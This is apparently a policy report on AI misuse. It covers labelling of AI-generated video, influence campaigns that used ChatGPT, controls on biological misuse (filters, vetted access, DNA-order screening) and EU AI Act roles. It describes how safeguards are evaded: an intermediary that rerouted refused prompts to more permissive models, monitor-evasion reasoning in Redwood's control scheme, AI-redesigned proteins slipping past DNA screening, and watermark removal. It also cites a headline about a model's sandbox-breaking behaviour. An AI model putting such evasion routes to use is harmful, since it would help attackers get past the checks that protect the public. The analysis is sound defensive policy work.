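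An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, but a detector can recognise the changes. It holds much less information than a C2PA record, but it is designed to survive compression, cropping and similar changes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible marks from images made by Google's generator and gave the images to Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini identified them as AI-generated in all five tests.

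Viewers can read the visible logo without a special tool, but it is also the most obvious label to remove. Axios reported that tutorials for removing Sora's logo appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the launch. Someone could also add a fake logo to real footage, so a logo is weaker evidence than a valid signature.

If the airport clip has none of these marks, we learn almost nothing about whether it is real. It could be genuine, or someone may have removed the marks or used an open-weight model that never added any. A missing signature would mean more if cameras routinely signed genuine footage. The C2PA standard allows this, and Sony and Nikon belong to the coalition behind it, but most real footage is still unsigned.

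### What platforms show

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, confirmed that it contained C2PA data naming OpenAI, and uploaded it to eight platforms with the default settings. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the clip was AI-made.

The publication Indicator has run larger audits. For the first, published the same month, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

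Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 repeat of an earlier labelling test, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved. These rates combine images and video, so the rates for video alone may differ.

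Some of the failures came from companies recording AI use in different ways. *AI disclosure on social media*, a report by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, examined the results. Meta's generator recorded AI use in a metadata field that the IPTC defines. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's version.

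Platforms also appear to leave some AI-generated videos unlabeled by choice. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform may therefore know that a video is AI-made without telling viewers.

The audits probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive videos, because Indicator used well-known generators. Most of these add some kind of mark, and a careful deceiver would choose one that doesn't. Platforms can try to recognise unmarked AI video from the footage itself. YouTube began doing this automatically on 27 May 2026, according to the marketing company Passionfruit, but Indicator's audits predate the change.

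Viewers can also check a video themselves, though the tools are uneven. Google offers a single interface that checks for both SynthID and C2PA data, but The Verge (2026) points out that this helps only if more generators add the marks. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. Ordinary chatbots are a poor substitute for these detectors. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of Sora videos as AI-generated, and xAI's Grok mistook the Sora logo for that of a news programme called "Sora News" and declared the clip authentic.

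### Political advertisers who don't disclose

A political campaign knows whether it used AI in an advertisement, so it can add a label even if the video has lost every technical mark. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American election advertising, found 220 political ads made at least partly with AI in the 2026 midterm campaign up to 11 October. The ads cost an estimated $137 million. According to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026), only 27% had an AI disclaimer.

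The true share of AI ads with a disclaimer may be even lower. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that the researchers found AI ads by following news reports, looking for odd visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. The last method finds only labelled ads, and subtle, unlabelled edits are easy to miss.

State laws seem to have made little difference so far. By June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had passed rules on AI media that apply to political advertising, but no federal law regulated its use in these ads. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, compared states with and without rules when the project had found 164 ads. Disclaimers appeared on 29% of the AI ads in states with rules and 32% in states without them, according to Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the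 2026 midterms* (2026). This is weak evidence that the laws fail, because some ads ran before a law took effect or used AI in a way the law doesn't cover. Tennessee's law, for example, applies only to deepfakes that impersonate candidates.

New York's Democratic Party has complained to the state's elections board about an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. The ad shows AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani talking in a park. It includes a notice of who paid for it but no notice that it used AI.

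An accurate label can also leave a deception in place. An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, showed him laughing over cards that read "Death to America". Its disclaimer disclosed that AI had helped create the ad, but not that the scene never happened. Chip Keating, a Republican candidate in Oklahoma, used a similar disclaimer on an ad in which AI had only enhanced the visuals, according to Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). Viewers of both ads learned that AI was involved, but only the El-Sayed ad showed an invented event.

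Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In an online experiment that Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and colleagues published in 2024, people found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had AI disclaimers. Attack ads with a disclaimer hurt the sponsor more than the target. This penalty would discourage fabricated attacks if every sponsor had to disclose, but while most get away with not disclosing, it mainly punishes the honest ones. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, has tried to benefit from the same distrust by ending his ads with "Made by humans, not A.I."

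### What labels do to viewers

Labels modestly reduce belief in AI-generated images. In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people saw social media posts with an AI image, some with a label and some without. The label reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The average person who saw a label was about as convinced as someone at the 40th to 42nd percentile of those who saw none. The label reduced willingness to share by less, 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

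Other experiments also found larger effects on belief than on behaviour. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled article on a representative sample of British adults, who rated it less accurate but otherwise responded much as they did without the label. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, a label made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or intention to share them.

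Labels may not make AI-written arguments any less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The message raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not significantly change this effect, ratings of accuracy or willingness to share, although 92% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, according to the published version.

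This result is fairly precise. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The finding may not transfer to video, because a video of a politician taking a bribe matters only if the bribe happened, whereas a good argument for paying student-athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues also used evidence-based messages, and suspect that a label might matter more for personal or emotional appeals.

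In the second experiment of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), 275 Americans read about a fictional local official and watched a minute of apparently secret footage of him in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the actor's face replaced. Before the video, they got no warning, a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as one. A control group saw a version in which noise covered the confession. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

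| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29, so the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63%. That is a large reduction for one sentence of text, but over a third of the deepfake's effect remained.

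In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty. The third experiment, which used a vegan influencer's fake confession to eating meat, gave similar results.

The scenario may have exaggerated this. The official was fictional, so participants had no other information to rely on and may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out such explanations. Someone who already knows a politician's record might dismiss a flagged video more easily.

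A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), also found that warnings gave only partial protection. In two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, a deepfake witness accused a local politician of a hit-and-run. Participants who had been warned still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together only roughly halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned group that heard she was a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a discredited accusation because rejecting it leaves them with no explanation of who did it.

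They also point out that their warning filled the screen for at least five seconds before the video, whereas real labels are often small. In Babwah Brennen's experiment, as many as 37% of participants didn't remember seeing the label.

Suppose platforms label a third of AI videos, as in Indicator's first audit, 63% of viewers notice the label, and noticing it removes 60% of the video's influence. Labels would then remove about an eighth of the total influence, or 38% if platforms labelled every video. These inputs come from different studies of different content, so the results are only rough estimates. In the earlier harm formula, the lower estimate would put d, the share of harm that a downstream defence stops, at about 0.13, far below the 0.9 assumed in the worked example.

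### Distrust of real content

Warnings that protect viewers from deepfakes can also discredit genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, wrongly flagging the real video reduced the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. The generic warning reduced it to 1.49, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. The groups had only about 40 people each, and the false flag had no significant effect in the third experiment. Clark and Lewandowsky still consider the risk serious enough to advise against generic warnings altogether. A politician caught on camera can already benefit from calling the recording a deepfake, an advantage that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend".

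Labelling some videos also affects how people judge the unlabelled ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work on the "implied truth effect", in which unlabelled items gain credibility when similar items have warnings. This happened even after researchers had explained the labelling policy to participants. If a platform labels a third of AI videos, the rest may therefore become more convincing than if none were labelled. The estimate of one eighth above does not include this effect.

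Labels can also put honest users at a disadvantage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, cites evidence that labels can reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI and that labelled posts can get less engagement. A video maker who earns money from views therefore has a reason not to label a harmless animation.

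One way to reduce these drawbacks is to label videos by potential harm instead of by how they were made. A platform could put a prominent warning on a fabricated scene of a real person and leave an AI-enhanced sunset alone. But platforms can't determine from metadata whether a scene misleads people, so someone would have to judge each video, and platforms would make mistakes that affect political speech.

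### Who must label under the law

Governments have begun to replace voluntary promises with legal duties. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the audit showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The laws in the EU, China and California differ mainly in which company or person they oblige to act:

| Law | Company that runs the generator | Platform that shows the video | Person or business that publishes it |
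|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must mark output in a form that machines can detect | No duty merely for hosting it | Must disclose deepfakes, except in purely personal use |
| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Must add visible labels and hidden data | Must check for the data and label the post | Must declare AI content when posting it |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Must add hidden data, offer a visible mark and provide a free detector | From January 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | No general duty |

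Article 50 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during that year EU lawmakers moved to give generators already on sale more time to add their marks. The article's disclosure duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical works. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists marking deepfakes as one way to do so, which gives regulators some influence over the platforms that Article 50 doesn't cover.

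China's rules come closest to covering the whole route from generator to viewer. A platform that finds hidden data identifying a post as AI-generated must label it that way. If it finds no such data but the user declares AI use, the label must say the post may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, the label must say the post is suspected of being AI-generated. Unlike a plain "AI" tag, these grades show viewers how strong the evidence is. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or provide tools for doing so.

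California's generator rules started in August 2026 and apply to services with more than a million monthly users. A developer that licenses its generator to another company must require that company to keep the hidden marks, and must withdraw the licence if it learns that the company has disabled them. California's duty on platforms targets the failure in the Washington Post's test, where platforms discarded the data.

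These laws can do little about someone who runs an open-weight generator at home and ignores the rules, because the only party then required to mark the video is the person trying to deceive people. They would have the most effect on the large volume of unlabelled content from mainstream tools, much of it posted by people who don't mean to mislead anyone.

### The campaigns that borrowed a reputation

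On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Neither campaign relied mainly on fake video. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine articles about the US-Iran war and to write emails offering them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen real outlets, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Readers saw a human byline in a publication they may already have trusted, and nothing indicated that ChatGPT had worked on the text.

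The reputation of the outlets that published the articles mattered more than the use of AI. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which typically got fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 on a scale researchers use to rate the impact of influence campaigns. It found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

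The Russian campaign used AI for even less of its work. It ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose Latin American employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They interviewed real experts and wrote most of the center's original content themselves. The operators said that in Peru they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

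OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the second-highest level and the highest it had given to any operation it had disrupted. The operators' own claims may be unreliable, because they had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

A labelling law would have changed very little here. Article 50 requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. An article in an edited publication meets both conditions. The Peruvian school event was real, so there was nothing to label.

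OpenAI's bans came late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the first Iranian article ran in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the operation had at least 14 months to publish before OpenAI announced the bans. Closing the accounts does not remove the articles, and the operators could switch to another model or, if they write passable English, carry on without one.

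OpenAI's access to the accounts still provided valuable evidence. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and those reports described the think tank, the school events and other parts of the campaign. Only a minority of the operators' work was AI-made, so a platform scanning for AI-made material would probably have missed most of the campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that the operators' attempt to save work had helped get them caught.

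The editors who received the articles were better placed than OpenAI to prevent publication, but they had to judge the writer instead of the text. Mailbox providers similarly judge senders by reputation, but newspapers have no automatic score for an unknown freelancer. A real expert's name doesn't guarantee that a source is genuine either. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes another campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2026. It centred on a supposed institute that listed as affiliates at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

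An editor can ask for a video call, contact a writer's previous employers or look at the writer's social media accounts. One of the Iranian personas, Ervin B. Hoskins, called himself an American freelance writer, but Instagram listed his account's location as Iran.

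## Biological misuse: refusal, vetted users and DNA-order screening

Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it has spread. A biological attacker may need to succeed only once, so a reputation system may have no earlier attacks to record. Labelling laboratory instructions as AI-written would give the attacker no new information. Anderljung and Hazell's test favours restricting access more strongly here than in any other case, because the harm could be enormous, later defences may come too late, and few people need help with the most dangerous techniques.

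But those few include the people who develop medicines. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. How much inconvenience these researchers should accept depends partly on how much models would help an attacker.

### How much models help

The largest laboratory trial on this question had fairly reassuring results for the models of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

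The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

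Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any individual task. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding and 55.3% of the others. People with AI got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled the five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

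The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that these models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

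Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, since better models can more easily stop giving wrong advice than teach someone to handle cells.

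The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But it tested only novices, and people with some training might have benefited more from the models, so the results are a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

Anthropic's own tests of newer models gave more worrying results. The company said in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 could beat experts on some biology tasks and could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two risk levels. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the models had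 reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November, after teams of experts used the model for 16 hours in an exercise. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

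These results don't contradict the Hong trial, because the exercise measured research and analysis by experts rather than laboratory work by novices. The time savings are also estimates rather than measurements against a group that worked without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody knows what score would count as reaching it. He also doubted that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

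### What the filters block

After Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers academic laboratories Claude credits but says that biologists and chemists will be limited to Opus models for now. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocks most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

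Vetted researchers can get the less restricted Mythos models through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. In September the programme was open only to selected American organisations, by invitation, R&D World reported. By November Anthropic was telling life sciences researchers that they could apply. Its security programme also began with invitations, but biologists have had to wait months longer than security testers for a way to apply.

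Filters protect only the traffic a company applies them to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for exchanges with contractors for 11 months. The contractors were far less likely to be dangerous than anonymous customers, but they were numerous, and the company had built the classifiers because it can't tell from a prompt who is dangerous.

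In September Anthropic described five cases in which it had banned users over biological research. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. One had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu research, which could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one. Classifiers had kept this researcher from using the most capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

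In another case, in May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through an intermediary platform that offered Claude to users in unsupported regions. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* explains that when Claude refused a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to other companies' more permissive models. The refusal therefore only moved the customer to another model, although that model may have given worse answers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities and through resellers.

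### Asking institutions to vouch for scientists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that content filters suit biology badly. They are writing mainly about specialised AI tools that design proteins, but much of the argument also applies to chatbots. A filter that looks for keywords is easy to get around. Comparing a design with known pathogens (a homology search) works only if the danger resembles something already in the database, so it misses new designs almost by definition. Predicting from a sequence alone whether a new protein will be harmful is beyond current methods. They therefore propose asking whether the user is trustworthy, as banks do, in three tiers:

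1. Researchers apply through their university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and vouches for the proposed use. The service hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust and demands more for riskier tools. It also rejects people on government lists, such as sanctions lists.
2. Software screens what the tool produces and flags anything that resembles a pathogen. A person then compares it with the researcher's declared purpose. Flu-like proteins make sense for someone developing a flu vaccine, but not for someone who said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy.
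3. The service monitors each user over time for signs that add up, such as repeated flagged designs. A person, not software, decides whether to suspend them.

An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse the tools can lose access for all its staff, and services could share their ban lists. The second tier uses the same imperfect searches that Feldman and colleagues criticise, but a match triggers a question instead of a refusal, so false alarms disrupt legitimate users less. The searches can still miss designs, and the scheme depends on the other two tiers to catch the people behind them.

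The institutions may be a weaker safeguard than the proposal assumes. A university is well placed to spot a student with no reason to study pathogens. But Anthropic linked the blocked grant application to a military research institute, and another of its five cases concerned a state-associated laboratory. Such employers might vouch for the work. The service would then have to distrust the institution itself, a political judgement that a company may not want to make about a foreign government's laboratory.

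Feldman and colleagues expect little extra burden for researchers, who already need approval for laboratory work and grants. This is plausible at a large university with a biosafety committee, but small start-ups and independent researchers would need to find a sponsor willing to take responsibility for them.

### Catching one request in a hundred

Vetting and monitoring might be enough to prevent catastrophic misuse even if users can still jailbreak the models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this case when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. It assumes that an amateur group would need many hours of advice to build a biological weapon, and so would make hundreds of requests or more. The developer would therefore have many chances to catch them.

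Redwood proposes removing the riskiest biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to customers who have shown a passport. The biology model would cost perhaps five times as much as the main one, partly to pay for monitoring. Several different AI monitors would check the requests and answers, experts would read the most suspicious ones, and anyone caught misusing the model would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI.

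Suppose the monitors catch each dangerous request with a probability of only 5%, and the attacker needs 100 requests. The developer would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). Suppose the monitors also send 0.1% of harmless requests to human reviewers. A service with a million harmless requests a day would then need 1,000 reviews a day, which is a lot of work but possible.

The result depends heavily on how many requests an attack takes. The chance of detection drops to 79% with 30 requests and to 40% with ten. Redwood acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough, but thinks this is unlikely. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, because each answer may help an attacker more.

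The calculation also treats each request as an independent chance of detection. An attacker who finds wording that fools the monitors once can probably use it again, which is why Redwood wants several monitors that work differently. A ban must also keep the person from returning. The operator who returned to Claude with new identities shows how hard this is, and a relay that mixes many customers' requests would make it harder. Redwood's argument therefore depends on passport checks, even though they can't reveal anyone's intentions.

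Even with a 99.4% chance of stopping each person, at least one of 200 would probably get through. Redwood proposes shutting down the service or strengthening the monitoring if more than three FBI investigations are open at once. Anthropic's current system resembles parts of this plan, since it passes suspicious requests to a weaker model and reserves a more permissive one for vetted users. Redwood says none of these measures help with open-weight models.

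### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker who gets help from an open-weight model may still have to buy DNA. Laboratories routinely order it from companies that make sequences to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This check works the same way whichever model the customer used.

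AI can also make screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI to redesign known dangerous proteins, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping its harmful function. heise online's *Study* reports that they ran over 75,000 of these variants through four commercial screening systems and that thousands got past.

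The researchers worked with the companies to update the screening software before publishing. In a second test, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, according to GlobalSpec. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. An attacker would also have to guess which variant would pass, and each rejected order would give the supplier a reason to report them. But if suppliers don't share those reports, the attacker can try another supplier.

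The fix was quick partly because researchers found the weakness first and the companies cooperated. Each new design method may require another update. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that someone has to pay for these updates and check that suppliers install them.

### What American law requires

Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, explains the main rules:

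- Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.
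- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, instead of leaving suppliers to vouch for themselves.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Feldman and colleagues want to put similar pressure on institutions that vouch for AI users, but with a company applying it instead of the government.

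Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt. A supplier that also serves customers covered by the rules may screen everyone, but one that serves only exempt customers has little reason to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, quotes experts who raise further problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could divide an order among suppliers so that none of them recognises it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part in time.

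Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter, signed in June by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, that asks for mandatory screening. Their companies have something to gain, since DNA suppliers would bear much of the cost, but the executives are right that screening can stop people who never use their models.

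The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

### The two checkpoints compared

| | Controls on the model | Screening of DNA orders |
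|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One developer's own service | Customers of suppliers that screen, whichever model they used |
| Substitutes | Open-weight models, more permissive services, resellers | Suppliers that don't screen, older benchtop machines, methods that need no ordered DNA |
| Effect on legitimate users | Biologists get a weaker model or apply for access | Some orders take longer while the supplier checks the customer |
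| Who pays | Developers, biologists and, under the three-tier scheme, their institutions | Mostly suppliers, with NIST testing the systems |

Open-weight models weaken controls on the model much more than they weaken DNA-order screening. If they lag in biology by roughly the four to seven months that AISI found for cyber capability, they probably already match the models in the Hong trial. In that case, the trial roughly measures the help that anyone can now get without a filter. Access control can still restrict the additional capabilities of the newest models. Anthropic said that Fable 5 offered weapon makers capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which suggests that these additional capabilities were substantial in August.

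Screening also burdens legitimate researchers less. A supplier can examine a specific sequence and ask the customer about it, while a chatbot's filter often has to judge a question that could come from hundreds of projects. But Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, and that a competitor that skips it may win the business. A universal screening requirement would remove that advantage, at least among suppliers that obey it.

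AI developers face a similar problem. A company with a strict biology filter may lose pharmaceutical customers to a more permissive competitor. Anthropic's strictness costs it more business and prevents less misuse while other capable models answer the same questions.

The two checkpoints work best against people unlike those Anthropic described in September. An isolated amateur might fail a passport check, be caught by the monitors or have no institution to vouch for them to a DNA supplier. A scientist at a state laboratory that supports the work could get past all three, because both checkpoints rely on institutions to identify legitimate users.

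Screening still falls well short of the goals that Monrad and colleagues (2026) set for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They work at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that also helped fund the Hong trial. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

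## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the chain

Most of the duties described so far come from contracts, voluntary commitments or conditions on public funding. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns companies legal duties according to their role. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for AI systems, the products people use. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, and a chatbot that a bank builds on it is an AI system.

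### Who counts as what

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it reads the rules for models. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will enforce it on this reading. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the Act's definitions for systems. In plain words, the main roles are:

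- **Provider of a general-purpose model:** a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether training took more than 10^23 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text.
- **Provider of a model with systemic risk:** the provider of one of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs here, and the Commission can add others.
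- **Downstream provider:** a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, usually someone else's.
- **Distributor:** a company that makes an AI system available in the EU without being its provider or importer.
- **Deployer:** a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes.

OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly providers of models with systemic risk. The Act applies to them even though they are American, because offering a model to EU customers through an API or a cloud service puts it on the EU market.

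Cloud hosts are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider, so Anthropic is presumably still the provider of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. AWS doesn't fit the definition of a distributor either, because the definition covers systems and AWS sells access to a model through Bedrock. AWS holds the stored text of Claude requests on Bedrock, but the rules for models give it no obvious duty to search that text for misuse. They also don't require hosts to verify their customers, which the US Commerce Department once proposed for other cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do have duties for the models they develop themselves.

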